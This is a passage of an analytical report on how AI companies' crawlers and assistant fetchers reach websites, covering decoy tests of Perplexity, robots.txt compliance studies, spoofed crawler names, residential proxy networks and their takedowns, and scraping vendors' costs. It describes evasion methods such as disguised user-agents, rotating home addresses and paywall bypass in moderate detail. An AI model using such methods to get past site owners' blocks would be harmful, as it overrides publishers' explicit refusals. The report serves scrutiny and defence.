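Measuring crawlers that hide their identity requires a way to recognise their requests without relying on the crawler's name or address. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, found a method that works for assistant fetchers. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI services about pages on their own two sites and gave each service a URL with a different tag. Any request containing xAI's tag came from the question they had put to xAI, whatever crawler name it carried.

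The results for three companies' fetchers, reached through the interfaces that the companies sell to developers, were very different:

| Company | Name given | Typical requests per question | Addresses used | Requested robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | 47 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | 235 | No |
| xAI | Safari or Chrome on a Mac | 6 | 7,774 | None identified |

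Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it fetched. OpenAI's never requested it, although Liu and colleagues had observed ChatGPT-User reading and obeying the file in November 2024. In between, OpenAI removed the wording that made ChatGPT-User subject to the rules, so the simplest explanation is that the company changed its policy. According to PPC Land, Perplexity now takes the same position on its own assistant fetcher. A good result in a compliance test can therefore become outdated as soon as an operator changes its policy.

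The robots.txt result for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is less certain. The researchers could tag the pages they asked about, but a fetcher requests robots.txt on its own, without a tag, so a request for the file under Safari's name could have come from xAI or from anyone else. Robots.txt on both test sites also allowed everything, so the experiment showed who reads the file but did not test whether Claude-User would obey a ban. For OpenAI, the absence of any request is still strong evidence that its fetcher does not check the file, unless it relies on a copy that another of the company's crawlers has downloaded.

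xAI's fetcher is the kind of visitor that the earlier studies could not have scored. Its requests came from more than a thousand networks, and when Chen and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. An operator looking at an ordinary log would see a handful of Mac users around the world opening the same page at the same moment. If the six requests for one question came from six addresses, the Duke formula would give the fetcher 1.0 for crawl delay. The researchers point out that studies which sort their logs by declared name would miss it.

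Chen and colleagues also sent refusals with a "Retry-After" line that asked the fetcher to wait ten seconds. No service waited that long and then tried again. Anthropic's fetcher gave up after one refusal, which spares the server as much as waiting would. OpenAI's gave up after a 429 but retried early after a 503, the code for an overloaded server. xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests. It sent between 4 and 14 requests for a page even when the server answered that the page was forbidden or did not exist.

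A site that counts requests can undercount the use of its pages even when the fetcher disguises nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a copy fetched for another. OpenAI kept its copies for about half an hour, while Anthropic and xAI in many cases kept theirs for a day or more. Chen and colleagues note that a publisher that charges for each fetch is paid once, however many answers use the copy. Reusing copies does reduce the load on the publisher's server.

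Stored copies also limit what a site owner can achieve by adding a ban later. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, whose researchers include the Duke and California studies' lead authors, tested this with 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each visitor received its own version of the text, with details such as a home town that no other visitor saw. After leaving the sites open for two months, the researchers took ten offline and put a full robots.txt ban on the other ten. They asked chatbots about the sites one and two weeks later. Of the 18 chatbots that had repeated invented details, 12 continued to do so for both groups of sites. The researchers name only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai as having stopped for both.

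That doesn't mean that 12 chatbots broke the ban. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* warns that search engines and AI companies had already stored the pages, and that answers containing details from the offline sites can only have come from such copies. Visits are also hard to date, because a crawler received the same invented details each time it returned. A home town in a chatbot's answer therefore identifies the crawler that collected it, but not whether the crawler visited before or after the ban. Testing obedience would require a site that had banned crawlers from its first day, which the researchers leave for future work.

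The same experiment suggests how many visitors a list of named crawlers leaves out. The 20 sites had no content that a person would look for, yet they attracted 4,042 different combinations of user-agent string and network, most of them from bots. Six of the 18 chatbots repeated details that the sites had given only to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeated details given to visitors under at least eight different browser and app names. Ten chatbots repeated details given to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave, often when the chatbot's maker had no connection with the search engine. To keep a site out of those chatbots' answers, its owner may have to remove it from search results too.

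## Decoy sites and identity checks on named crawlers

A decoy test can catch even a crawler that hides its name. The tester publishes a page that almost nobody could know about, forbids a company's software to read it, and then asks the company's chatbot what the page contains. If the chatbot's answer is correct, the company obtained the page's content, and the tester can often tell how from the server's log for that minute. A tester can also close every route to a page except one, so that any of its content in a chatbot's answer must have come by that route.

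The decoy page has to contain something nobody could guess, because a chatbot can make up a plausible summary from a headline. In June 2024 the technology magazine Wired typed its own headlines into Perplexity, an AI search service. According to heise online's *Crawler without limits*, some of the summaries followed the articles closely and others were inaccurate, including one that falsely claimed Wired had reported that a police officer had committed a crime.

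### Two tests of Perplexity in June 2024

Robb Knight, a web developer, banned AI crawlers in his site's robots.txt and set his server to answer them with a 403. He then published a post about the block and asked Perplexity what the post was about. The post's URL gave away its subject, but Gruber (2024) quotes Knight as saying that the summary included details Perplexity "couldn’t have just guessed". Pixel Envy's *Perplexity A.I. Is Lying About Its User Agent* recounts that another site owner had already found the visitor's user-agent string in a server log. The string was that of Chrome on Windows 10, and the requests did not seem to come from the IP addresses that Perplexity published.

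Knight had set up the same block for MacStories, a technology news site. When its staff tested the block, OpenAI's product returned an error but Perplexity still reached the site, according to MacStories' *Wired Confirms Perplexity Is Bypassing Efforts by Websites*. Wired then built a new website, and a reporter asked Perplexity to summarise it. Immediately afterwards, the site's log showed a visit from an Amazon server whose IP address Perplexity had not listed. Knight had seen the same address in his own test.

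That address had visited sites belonging to Condé Nast, Wired's publisher, at least 822 times in three months. About nine visits a day looks more like fetching pages to answer users' questions than bulk copying, but Condé Nast keeps only a fraction of its logs, so the true number was probably much higher. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied that Wired misunderstood how Perplexity and the web work. The company also removed the link to its address list from its documentation.

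### Cloudflare's test in August 2025

A year later, some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages. They had banned it in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both its declared crawler, PerplexityBot, and its declared assistant fetcher, Perplexity-User. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

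They first confirmed that the firewall was stopping both programs on the pages in question. Then they bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed, and did not publicise them. They gave each domain a robots.txt file that banned all automated visitors from the whole site, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared programs. Finally, they asked Perplexity questions about the domains, and it gave detailed information about their contents.

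When the firewall blocked the declared crawler, a visitor with a Chrome on macOS user-agent string also requested the pages. It used several IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, switched between them when it met restrictions, and changed networks. Cloudflare fingerprinted this visitor using network signals and machine learning, and reported seeing it on tens of thousands of domains. It estimated the disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under the name Perplexity-User. On those figures, between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's requests were disguised.

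When Cloudflare blocked the disguised visitor too, Perplexity used other websites instead, and its answers lost the details of the original pages. This is the strongest evidence in the test because it links the disguised visits to the content of the answers.

Corral and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped. The researchers then removed the robots.txt ban and served a block page instead, and the fetcher stopped again. No other visitor appeared in its place either time.

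The first half of that comparison is out of date, because OpenAI has since dropped its commitment to apply robots.txt to ChatGPT-User. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports data for early 2026 from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. In that data, ChatGPT-User fetched disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that banned it by name. But it did so under its own name, so sites can still block it with a firewall.

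### Did Cloudflare count somebody else's traffic?

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or made a basic mistake. Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025) quotes the company accusing Cloudflare of hiding its methods and of blaming Perplexity for 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers in the cloud for other companies' software. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 BrowserBase requests a day, for "highly specialized tasks", according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. If that figure is right, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic more than 60-fold, and such traffic was about 0.2% of Perplexity's requests.

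The figure of 3 to 6 million is much less certain than the rest of the findings. It depends on the fingerprint, because a handful of decoy domains cannot produce a count of millions. A fingerprint recognises software, so it could match many of BrowserBase's customers if they use the same browser with the same settings. Cloudflare did not publish the fingerprint, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

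Misattribution does not explain the visits to the decoy domains, though. BrowserBase's other customers had no reason to visit unadvertised sites just as Cloudflare was asking Perplexity about them, and the content of those sites appeared in Perplexity's answers. If a BrowserBase browser fetched the pages, it almost certainly did so on Perplexity's instructions. Daring Fireball also notes that the reply does not explain why a generic browser identity appeared on sites that disallowed the declared one.

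Corral and colleagues don't describe a matching domain that let Perplexity-User in, so it is hard to tell whether the refusal triggered the disguised visit or whether Perplexity routinely sent a second browser to some pages. The switching of addresses after refusals suggests that the refusal triggered the visit, but readers have only Cloudflare's description of that switching.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the result. As iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* notes, the company sells bot management and had recently launched a campaign to help websites block AI crawlers. Its post about Perplexity explains which of its products stop the disguised visitor. This is a good reason to be wary of the traffic estimate, but a weaker reason to doubt the decoy result, because Knight and Wired had no blocking service to sell and had found much the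 same thing 14 months earlier.

### Is a fetch for a user the same as crawling?

Perplexity also argues that Cloudflare misunderstood what it was looking at. Perplexity distinguishes crawlers, which gather pages in advance, from agents that "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific", as quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt, but argued that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to software acting for that person. Montti, a writer on search marketing, thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

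The test's design partly supports Perplexity here. Cloudflare's staff typed the questions, so the resulting visits were fetches for a user. The test therefore provides no evidence that Perplexity copies forbidden sites in bulk or trains models on them, and "stealth crawler" is a loaded name for a program that may have opened a single page to answer a question.

But the argument only justifies ignoring robots.txt. Cloudflare's firewall had also refused Perplexity-User, the name Perplexity gives to fetches for users, so the site had turned down the kind of visit Perplexity was defending. The visitor that got through used a different name and an unlisted address. If fetching for a user is legitimate, the company could make that case under its own name and accept that some sites will refuse.

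Google-Agent ignores robots.txt on the grounds that a user asked for the page. But TollBit (2026) found that it sends a clear user-agent string, and that Google publishes the agent's IP addresses and is experimenting with cryptographic signatures for it. A site can therefore block Google-Agent in a few minutes.

Perplexity could answer that nobody expects readers to ask permission before choosing a browser, and that a site which can recognise assistants will refuse them all, even the well-behaved ones. This serious worry is close to EFF's objection to cryptographic identification. But the comparison with a browser is imperfect, because a browser shows the page and its advertisements to the person who asked for it, while Chen and colleagues found that several companies' fetchers keep a copy and use it to answer other people. There is still a disagreement about whether the owner of a public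 page may choose which tools people read it with. Decoys can't resolve that disagreement, and Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent raises a version of it.

### Reddit's post for Google alone

In its *Complaint* (2025) against Perplexity and three companies that supply scraping services, Reddit says it created a decoy post that only Google's search crawler could reach. It says Perplexity's answers contained the post's text within hours, and concludes that Perplexity or one of the other defendants had copied it from Google's search results.

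These are allegations, and the conclusion depends on how well Reddit blocked other ways of reaching the post. Reddit does not explain in its account of the test how it admitted only Google. If it had relied on the user-agent string, anyone using Googlebot's name could have read the post directly. Checking visitors against Google's published addresses would have prevented that, and a company with Reddit's resources probably did so. Even then, the test would show that the text came through Google, but not who collected it. The complaint leaves this open by accusing Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants".

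In 2024, Reddit demanded that Perplexity stop using its content, and Perplexity replied that it would respect Reddit's robots.txt. Perplexity could have kept that promise and still obtained the post from a copy of Google's results, because robots.txt applies only to visits to Reddit itself.

### What commercial scrapers do on a test server

A commercial scraping service's behaviour is easier to test than an AI company's because anyone can buy a subscription to the service. The tester has it scrape a page on their own server and examines the requests that arrive. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) describes an April 2026 audit of this kind, for which TollBit bought each service's top-tier plan.

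None of the scrapers requested robots.txt before fetching the page, and all of them used the user-agent strings of ordinary browsers. One sent requests from at least ten addresses within a single second. Several sent a false referrer header to make it look as though the visitor had come from a Google search result. Some switched from Chrome's user-agent string to Firefox's when the server checked for signs of Chrome.

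TollBit also pointed the scrapers at 30 well-known publishers' sites, about half of which had paywalls. Some scrapers returned complete paywalled articles. They consistently got past paywalls that send the whole article to the browser and then hide it with a script. The scrapers failed completely in three cases, and the distinguishing feature of those sites was a paywall that the server applied before sending the page.

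The audit supports TollBit's sales pitch, since a publisher who believes robots.txt and ordinary blocking don't work has more reason to buy the company's services. TollBit doesn't name the scrapers or say how many it ran on its own server, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. But it knew the requests on that server came from services it had paid, which is more than most site operators know about their visitors. The audit shows what these services can do for a customer, but not which AI companies use them.

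An AI company's own chatbot can produce similar traffic. In December 2025 Jerome Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection, asked xAI's Grok to fetch one page. PPC Land reports that Segura's server received 16 requests from 12 addresses and that none mentioned xAI or Grok. Some were disguised as Chrome on a Mac or Safari on an iPhone, and some came through American home internet providers.

Segura apparently did not tag the page's address, a step Chen and colleagues later took, so some of the 16 requests may have come from unrelated visitors who arrived at the same moment. Seven of the requests used the name of a generic programming tool and came within one second, as requests from an unrelated vulnerability scanner might. Even without those seven, there were nine disguised requests for one page.

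### How to check a crawler's name

A visitor that calls itself GPTBot, unlike one that calls itself Chrome, makes a claim about who operates it, and a site can check that claim. Jahn explains two common methods in *Verify AI crawlers and agents*, an article from Centinel, which sells tools for controlling bots.

The simpler method is to look up the visitor's IP address in the list that the operator publishes for that particular bot. An address on OpenAI's GPTBot list does not confirm that the visitor is ChatGPT-User. Anthropic has one list for all three of its bots, so a match confirms that the request came from Anthropic but not the bot's purpose.

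The other method uses the domain name system, the directory that links host names to IP addresses. The site looks up the host name registered for the visitor's address and checks that it ends in an expected domain, such as googlebot.com. It then looks up that host name and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can register any host name for it, even one under googlebot.com, but only Google can decide which addresses those names lead to.

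Jahn recommends recording a failed check separately from one that the site could not complete. If a list doesn't load, the visitor's identity is unknown, and treating every visitor as an impostor would block genuine crawlers.

### How many names are false

Between late June and 21 September 2026, Centinel checked the identity of crawlers on the news and media sites it protects. Digiday reports that on a typical site, one in seven requests using Googlebot's name failed the check. The failure rate was 84% for GPTBot and 99% for Perplexity-User. Of the false Googlebots, 94% had copied the version details of Google's real crawler, so a site could not have detected them by looking for a badly written name.

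HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) examined two weeks of traffic from July 2025 under the names of 16 AI crawlers and fetchers, and found that only 5.7% of requests were spoofed. HUMAN also sells bot defences. ChatGPT-User had the highest share of spoofed requests, about one in six. For Perplexity-User the share was about one in 89, whereas Centinel found 99 in 100.

Part of the gap comes from the way the companies calculated their figures. HUMAN added all the requests together, while Jahn explains that 84% is the figure for the median news site. Suppose three sites receive requests under GPTBot's name:

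| Site | Requests | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| B | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| C | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| All three together | 100,200 | 1,174 | 1.2% |

At the median site, 84% of requests are false, but across all sites combined the share is only 1.2%. Centinel's figure can help the owner of an ordinary news site decide whether to trust the names in a log, but it doesn't measure what share of GPTBot traffic on the web is false.

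Centinel's choice of sites probably matters too. Many news publishers ban GPTBot, and the real GPTBot obeyed such bans when Liu and colleagues tested it. If the genuine crawler mostly stays away from a site that bans it while impostors ignore the ban, a larger share of the site's apparent GPTBot traffic is fake, even if the number of impostors doesn't change.

Neither explanation works as well for Perplexity-User, which generally ignores robots.txt. A failed check only shows that an address was missing from Perplexity's list, so some of those failures could be genuine visits from unlisted addresses. Knight, Wired and Cloudflare all saw Perplexity use unlisted addresses, although in those cases it identified itself as a browser.

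HUMAN's count of false ChatGPT-User requests raises a similar doubt. Nearly all of them came from the same Microsoft network as the genuine ones, and some came from addresses very close to OpenAI's official ranges. HUMAN thinks the senders chose these addresses to fool sites that check only the network. But the three nearby addresses it gives as examples all end in zero, as addresses do when a log blanks out the last number to protect privacy. If that happened here, some of the "false" requests were real. This would not easily explain all of them, because the false traffic held steady at about 2 million requests a day while the genuine traffic rose and fell.

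### Who gets the blame

Many programs that pose as AI crawlers have nothing to do with AI. The security company GreyNoise found programs using AI crawlers' names while searching websites for files containing passwords. None of their addresses were on the lists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses*. Forrester, in *81.8% of My “AI Assistant” Traffic Was Fake*, reports similar impostors on a new site with hardly any readers. Over two weeks, the site logged 33 visits under the names of AI assistants, of which six were genuine, and 799 requests under Googlebot's name, of which 107 were genuine. Some of the false assistants used ChatGPT's name to request a file of secrets.

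An owner who trusted those names would blame OpenAI for an attempted break-in. Google has had this problem for longer. Digital Seams' *Most Googlebots are fake* argues that people who complain about Googlebot overloading their sites are usually seeing somebody else's bots. False names also distort studies of robots.txt. If 84% of requests under GPTBot's name come from impostors that fetch forbidden pages, a log sorted by name will show GPTBot breaking the rules in 84% of its requests, even if OpenAI's crawler never does.

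AI companies can also hide their own scraping behind false names. A company that wants forbidden pages can pose as Googlebot, which few sites are willing to block, and a failed identity check will show that the name is false but not who used it. HUMAN describes one scraper that visited a blog about AI more than 7,000 times a day under the names of Perplexity's, Mistral's and OpenAI's fetchers. It used over 10,000 IP addresses, 61% of which made only one or two requests. The operator could have been a rival AI company, a data broker or a student.

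Widespread forgery also lets a company whose crawler misbehaves claim that the visits were forged. Site owners can easily check that claim if the company publishes a list of its crawler's addresses. They couldn't do so for PerplexityBot while Perplexity's list was missing in 2024. Perplexity now publishes a list for each of its two declared programs, but neither list helps with requests that carry Chrome's name and come from unlisted addresses, like those that reached Cloudflare's decoy domains.

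## The trade in home internet addresses and resold pages

A company whose requests keep getting refused can rent home internet connections from which websites still accept requests. To supply those connections, a residential proxy service needs relay software in millions of homes or a deal with those homes' internet providers.

### How a proxy network gets into homes

Some people join willingly, through apps that pay them for "unused bandwidth", but they may not know what they are selling. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) reports that 17.2% of the Americans surveyed used such an app, but only 8.8% of all respondents could correctly identify how a residential proxy works. Even if all of that 8.8% were app users, about half of the app users did not understand how the proxies work.

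Proxy companies also pay software developers to put ready-made relay code in their apps, and the Chinese company IPIDEA usually pays per download, according to SecurityWeek. These companies often target televisions. Spur, a firm that tracks proxies, examined the roughly 3,000 apps in each of LG's and Samsung's television app stores. It found code that turns the set into a permanent relay in more than 42% of the LG apps and over a quarter of the Samsung ones, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in June. Many of these apps disclosed this in fine print that viewers have to scroll through with a remote control, and a child who installs a game can enrol the whole household. LG and Samsung have since moved to ban these apps.

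Other devices come with the software already installed. Cheap unbranded TV boxes, sold for streaming pirated films and sport, often contain it. *The Threat of Residential Proxies* (Ristić, 2026) describes how a digital photo frame could contain it too.

Customers mostly buy access by the gigabyte, and the service picks an address for each request. Some sellers screen their customers. Massive told a trade conference that it turned away 69% of prospective buyers, according to Proxyway's *Proxy Market News* (2026). But Spur found that NetNut, the Israeli network that Qurium suspected of carrying the scrape of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), sold access to individuals without meaningful checks, and that its resellers typically did no checks.

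### What the takedowns revealed

In late January 2026, Google and its partners took legal action to seize the domain names that IPIDEA used to control its relays. IPIDEA had been running a daily pool of nearly 10 million devices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* reports that IPIDEA sold the pool under 13 brands and that Google removed hundreds of apps containing IPIDEA's code from its Android platform. Users of many of the apps Google examined had not been told that they were joining a proxy network. Google concluded that sellers' claims to source addresses ethically "are often incorrect or overstated".

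The brands mostly sell the same addresses. IPinfo, which collects data on internet addresses, found that between 74% and 88% of the addresses at IPIDEA-affiliated services also appeared at 11 or more other services, as iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports. One address appeared in 101 different pools. Closing a brand therefore leaves most of its devices on sale elsewhere. After Google acted, the number of active addresses at two linked brands fell by more than 99.8%, but their servers still responded to direct connections.

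Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that NetNut had become significantly more popular after the IPIDEA takedown and matched IPIDEA on size, quality and price per gigabyte.

In June several security firms linked NetNut to Popa, relay software that had been running on TV boxes for about four years. Synthient ran a copy and saw NetNut customers' traffic pass through it. More than 20 publishers had apps containing Popa, and none asked users for consent, although recent versions of the code can request it. NetNut's parent company, Alarum Technologies, rejected the word "botnet" and said the reports contained inaccurate assertions and flawed deductions. The developer whose company created Popa said he had sold and licensed it to third parties years earlier and did not control how they used it. His account might explain where the code came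 from, but not why NetNut's traffic was going through it.

On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control its relays and set Android's built-in protection to disable apps containing NetNut's code. *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) estimates that the operation cut the pool of devices "by millions".

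Estimates of NetNut's size differ widely because they count different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Devices | At least 2 million |
| Lumen, an internet carrier | Addresses in a day | 1.5 to 2.5 million |
| Nokia Deepfield | Sources in a day at 26 of at least 359 relay servers | 750,000 |
| Alarum Technologies | Addresses supporting the network | More than 80 million |

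If Nokia's 26 relay servers were typical and no device used more than one, the whole network would have had about 10 million sources a day. Devices may well use several, so the real figure is probably lower. Alarum's number is the hardest to interpret because home addresses change and the company did not give the period over which it counted them. Sellers also exaggerate. IPIDEA advertised over a million proxies in Australia and New Zealand, but Synthient saw 50,902 of its addresses there in a week.

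Google warns that an operator whose own network shrinks starts buying capacity from competitors and carries on as a reseller. Seizing an operator's domains also doesn't remove its software from the computers where it was installed. In September, Corrons and Rubín of the security company Gen still found NetNut's software on about 474,000 of the Windows computers that Gen protects, though those copies may no longer have a working server to connect to.

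### Qurium's borrowed addresses

Before the firms published their findings on Popa, Qurium had tried to work out how anyone could send requests to ARIJ from 1.35 million addresses in a day. It reports in *Opaque Scrapers Hiding in the Crowd* that addresses used more than once typically reappeared after more than two hours. More than 97% of the traffic it recorded from a large Vietnamese provider had the same low-level connection settings, which is odd for traffic from unrelated households.

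Qurium suspected that internet providers were lending out their subscribers' addresses without any software in the home. A company called DiViNetworks had marketed a way for providers to earn money from spare bandwidth, and Alarum, under an earlier name, had bought NetNut and some of the assets NetNut ran on from DiViNetworks. Qurium built a small version of such a system in its laboratory. A router received web requests through a tunnel, replaced the sender's address with one belonging to the provider, and sent the replies back through the tunnel. This worked, but if a subscriber happened to be using the same address and port to reach the same site, the subscriber's reply could go to the scraper instead. Avoiding such collisions would require using each address briefly and infrequently, as the ARIJ scraper did.

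The experiment shows that the method is possible, but not that the ARIJ scraper used it. A large pool of TV boxes could produce the same pattern, since boxes running the same operating system would share many connection settings. The evidence that NetNut was involved is stronger, because researchers who map proxy networks had independently classified the traffic as NetNut's. Deals with internet providers did exist, though. The July seizures included the domain of DiViNetworks, which supplied NetNut with addresses through direct contracts with providers, according to *The FBI & Google Disrupt NetNut's Residential Proxy Network* (Dubois, 2026).

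### The AI customers

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' use of these networks comes from the sellers. Alarum's chief executive, Shachar Daniel, told investors in May 2026, five weeks before the seizures, that AI training and related work had made up none of its customers' business a year earlier. Alarum Technologies' *Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts traffic at more than 50 petabytes a month, up from about 5 at the end of 2024 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Alarum attributed its 64% rise in revenue mainly to large AI-related customers. When an analyst asked about Cloudflare's charges for crawling and the enforcement of robots.txt, Daniel replied that nothing had changed significantly. Alarum said more than 85% of requests were succeeding.

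Alarum reported revenue from the AI industry as well as ambitions to serve it, and others in the trade also describe a shift toward AI customers. Proxyway, a site that reviews proxy sellers, found in its 2026 market report that AI had become some sellers' largest customer group.

None of these accounts names a customer. Google's statement on NetNut focuses on criminals and spies and mentions no AI company. In one week of June, 316 such groups used suspected NetNut addresses. Perplexity told iTnews in 2025 that it did not use Olostep, a crawling service marketed to AI companies, or Mellowtel, the relay code that Olostep offers to app developers.

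Wikimedia's engineers handle incoming scraper traffic every day. In the abstract of *Dr Strangebot*, a talk at their 2026 hackathon, they blame scrapers "mostly born out of the 'AI' gold rush" that ignore robots.txt and use residential proxies. This is an informed opinion, but the abstract gives no figures and doesn't explain how they know what the scrapers are for.

### Buying the page instead of the connection

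Instead of using proxies, a buyer can order finished pages from a scraping vendor. The analyst's report that Digiday cited in 2026 counted 21 vendors selling publishers' content, and TollBit's index lists nearly 40. The totals depend on which companies are included, because many proxy companies now sell scraping too. In October 2026, Oxylabs, Decodo, Webshare, ScrapingBee and Honeygain formed a group called Source.ai, which combines sellers of home connections and scraping services under one parent. Amir (2026), in *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands*, puts the group's value at $3.6 billion and reports its claim that AI agents have quadrupled demand.

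Buying pages lets an AI company obtain content from sites that ban its crawler while the crawler itself follows the rules. Suppose a newspaper's robots.txt bans the company's declared crawler. The crawler complies, but the company orders the same articles from a vendor, which sends its requests through several hundred home internet connections and identifies them as coming from Chrome. In the newspaper's log, these requests look like several hundred readers who each opened an article. A study of declared crawlers would find the company fully compliant, and a charge on its declared crawler would bring in nothing.

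The company might not know how the vendor got the articles, but that is becoming harder to believe of a careful buyer. Andrew Harris, a former engineering lead at the data company ZoomInfo, told a scraping conference in October that AI companies now care where each record comes from. He ranked freshness even higher. Demand for fresh copies gives vendors a reason to fetch pages again, though it would hardly explain the repeated downloads of LWN's twenty-year-old articles.

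### Does paying only for successful requests multiply the traffic?

Some vendors bill only for requests that succeed. Readers of LWN have suggested that this is another cause, because it gives vendors an incentive to send the same request from many addresses at once and charge for whichever gets through.

Oxylabs charges between $0.50 and $1.50 per thousand successful requests on its entry plan, depending on the target. At $1 per thousand, a vendor receives 0.1 cents per page. If each attempt uses 100 kilobytes and bandwidth costs the vendor $2 a gigabyte, an attempt costs 0.02 cents, so the vendor can make five attempts per page before it loses money. It can afford more if the failed attempts return only short refusal pages. The website has to answer every attempt without payment.

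So the vendor has a good reason to keep trying, but less reason to send several copies of a request at once. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A vendor that tries one address after another needs two attempts per page on average. If it sends six copies at once, at least one succeeds 98% of the time, but on average three do, and the customer pays for only one. The other two waste bandwidth. Simultaneous copies make sense when speed matters, such as when a chatbot user is waiting for an answer, and vendors might send them under any billing method.

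Charging by the gigabyte creates a conflict of interest, because the proxy seller earns more from each duplicate download, while the customer pays for the duplicates and wants fewer of them.

No evidence confirms that success-only billing causes the duplicate requests. TollBit's audit found one scraper using ten addresses within a second, and Chen and colleagues saw xAI's fetcher send about six overlapping requests per question. Both findings fit the readers' theory, but a preference for speed would explain them equally well. TollBit bought only the top plan from each vendor, so it could not compare billing methods. Someone could test the theory by ordering the same pages from one vendor under both kinds of plan and counting the requests that arrive.

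### What it costs to hide

Bandwidth prices give a rough estimate of the evasion cost, which is what a client pays per page to avoid being identified, limited or charged. Decodo advertises residential traffic from $2 a gigabyte, and Bright Data's *Residential Proxies Pricing* lists rates from $5.88, or $2.94 with a temporary discount. If a gigabyte costs $3 and a page is 100 kilobytes, a thousand pages cost 30 cents and a million cost $300. On the same assumptions, the bandwidth for the 1.75 million visits in the ARIJ scrape would have cost about $525.

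Large customers may pay far less than list prices, judging by Alarum's results. Its quarterly revenue of $11.7 million, divided by at least 150 million gigabytes of traffic, comes to under 8 cents a gigabyte, which would put a thousand pages below one cent. That average may include cheaper traffic that never passed through a home, so it is a poor guide to the residential price.

The estimate of 30 cents per thousand pages leaves out several costs. If failed attempts use as much bandwidth as successful ones, the cost rises to 35 cents when 85% of attempts succeed and to $3 when only 10% do. The estimate also assumes 100 kilobytes per page, which is enough for the text of an article but not for its pictures and scripts. A browser that downloads two megabytes per page would use $6 of bandwidth per thousand pages, and running the browser also takes computing power.

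The 30-cent estimate can be checked against vendors' prices, which have to cover bandwidth and computing. According to Proxyway, Decodo charges 15 to 50 cents per thousand requests with basic proxies, and 85 cents to $1.50 with premium proxies and a browser that runs the page's scripts. The estimate is therefore about right for simple pages, but prices for well-defended pages are about three to five times higher. Any per-request charge has to compete with these prices.

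Legal risk is harder to estimate. A vendor's price may cover some of the vendor's own risk, but the buyer can't work out from it what a lawsuit over the pages would cost. This risk has already affected sellers. Alarum's shares lost about two thirds of their value in the week after the FBI's action.

### Prices since the takedowns

Brundage had attributed the falling price of residential proxies largely to networks that rely on botnets, such as IPIDEA. If that is right, removing millions of hijacked devices should make the remaining connections more expensive.

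There is little sign so far that the takedowns have raised prices, which were already falling fast beforehand. Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide* (2026) cites a median of about $4 a gigabyte for small purchases in 2025, down 53% in a year. In May 2026, about four months after the action against IPIDEA, Proxyway reported that residential proxies still cost up to 75% less than three years earlier. It also found that the major sellers had stopped their price war. Scarcer supply could have ended the price war, but so could the surge in AI demand.

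There is less evidence from the period since July. Nobody has published a before-and-after price series for NetNut's market, and list prices don't show what resellers paid for replacement capacity. But at the end of August, eight weeks after the seizures, Bright Data was still offering residential customers half off for three months, and sellers don't usually discount when they are short of supply.

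## Experiments on detecting AI browsing agents

Renting a home connection changes the address a website sees, but not the program sending the request. Fingerprinting recognises the program by its traits instead. Two experiments in 2026 tested fingerprinting on browsing agents.

### What a site can observe

A site can detect some traits before it sends a page. To set up an encrypted connection, a client first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The list depends on the client's software library, so Firefox, Chrome and a simple download program each send a different one. Sites often condense the list into a short code called a JA4 fingerprint. A Python program that identifies itself as Chrome still sends its Python library's list, and a proxy normally passes that list on unchanged.

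Once a page loads, a script on it can read the browser's version, screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and permissions. The combination of these values is often rare, though few of them are rare on their own. The script can also detect contradictions in what the browser reports. Fayolle and colleagues found that Crawl4AI, an open-source crawling tool, sent a user-agent string with an older version number than the one a script read from its browser.

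Behavioural traits include typing rhythm, scrolling patterns and mouse movements. They depend on how an agent's software operates the browser, so they too stay the same when the agent changes its name or IP address. But a site can observe them only if the visitor interacts with the page, so they don't help against the visitors that fetched a page or two from LWN and left.

### Six agents against nine sets of defences

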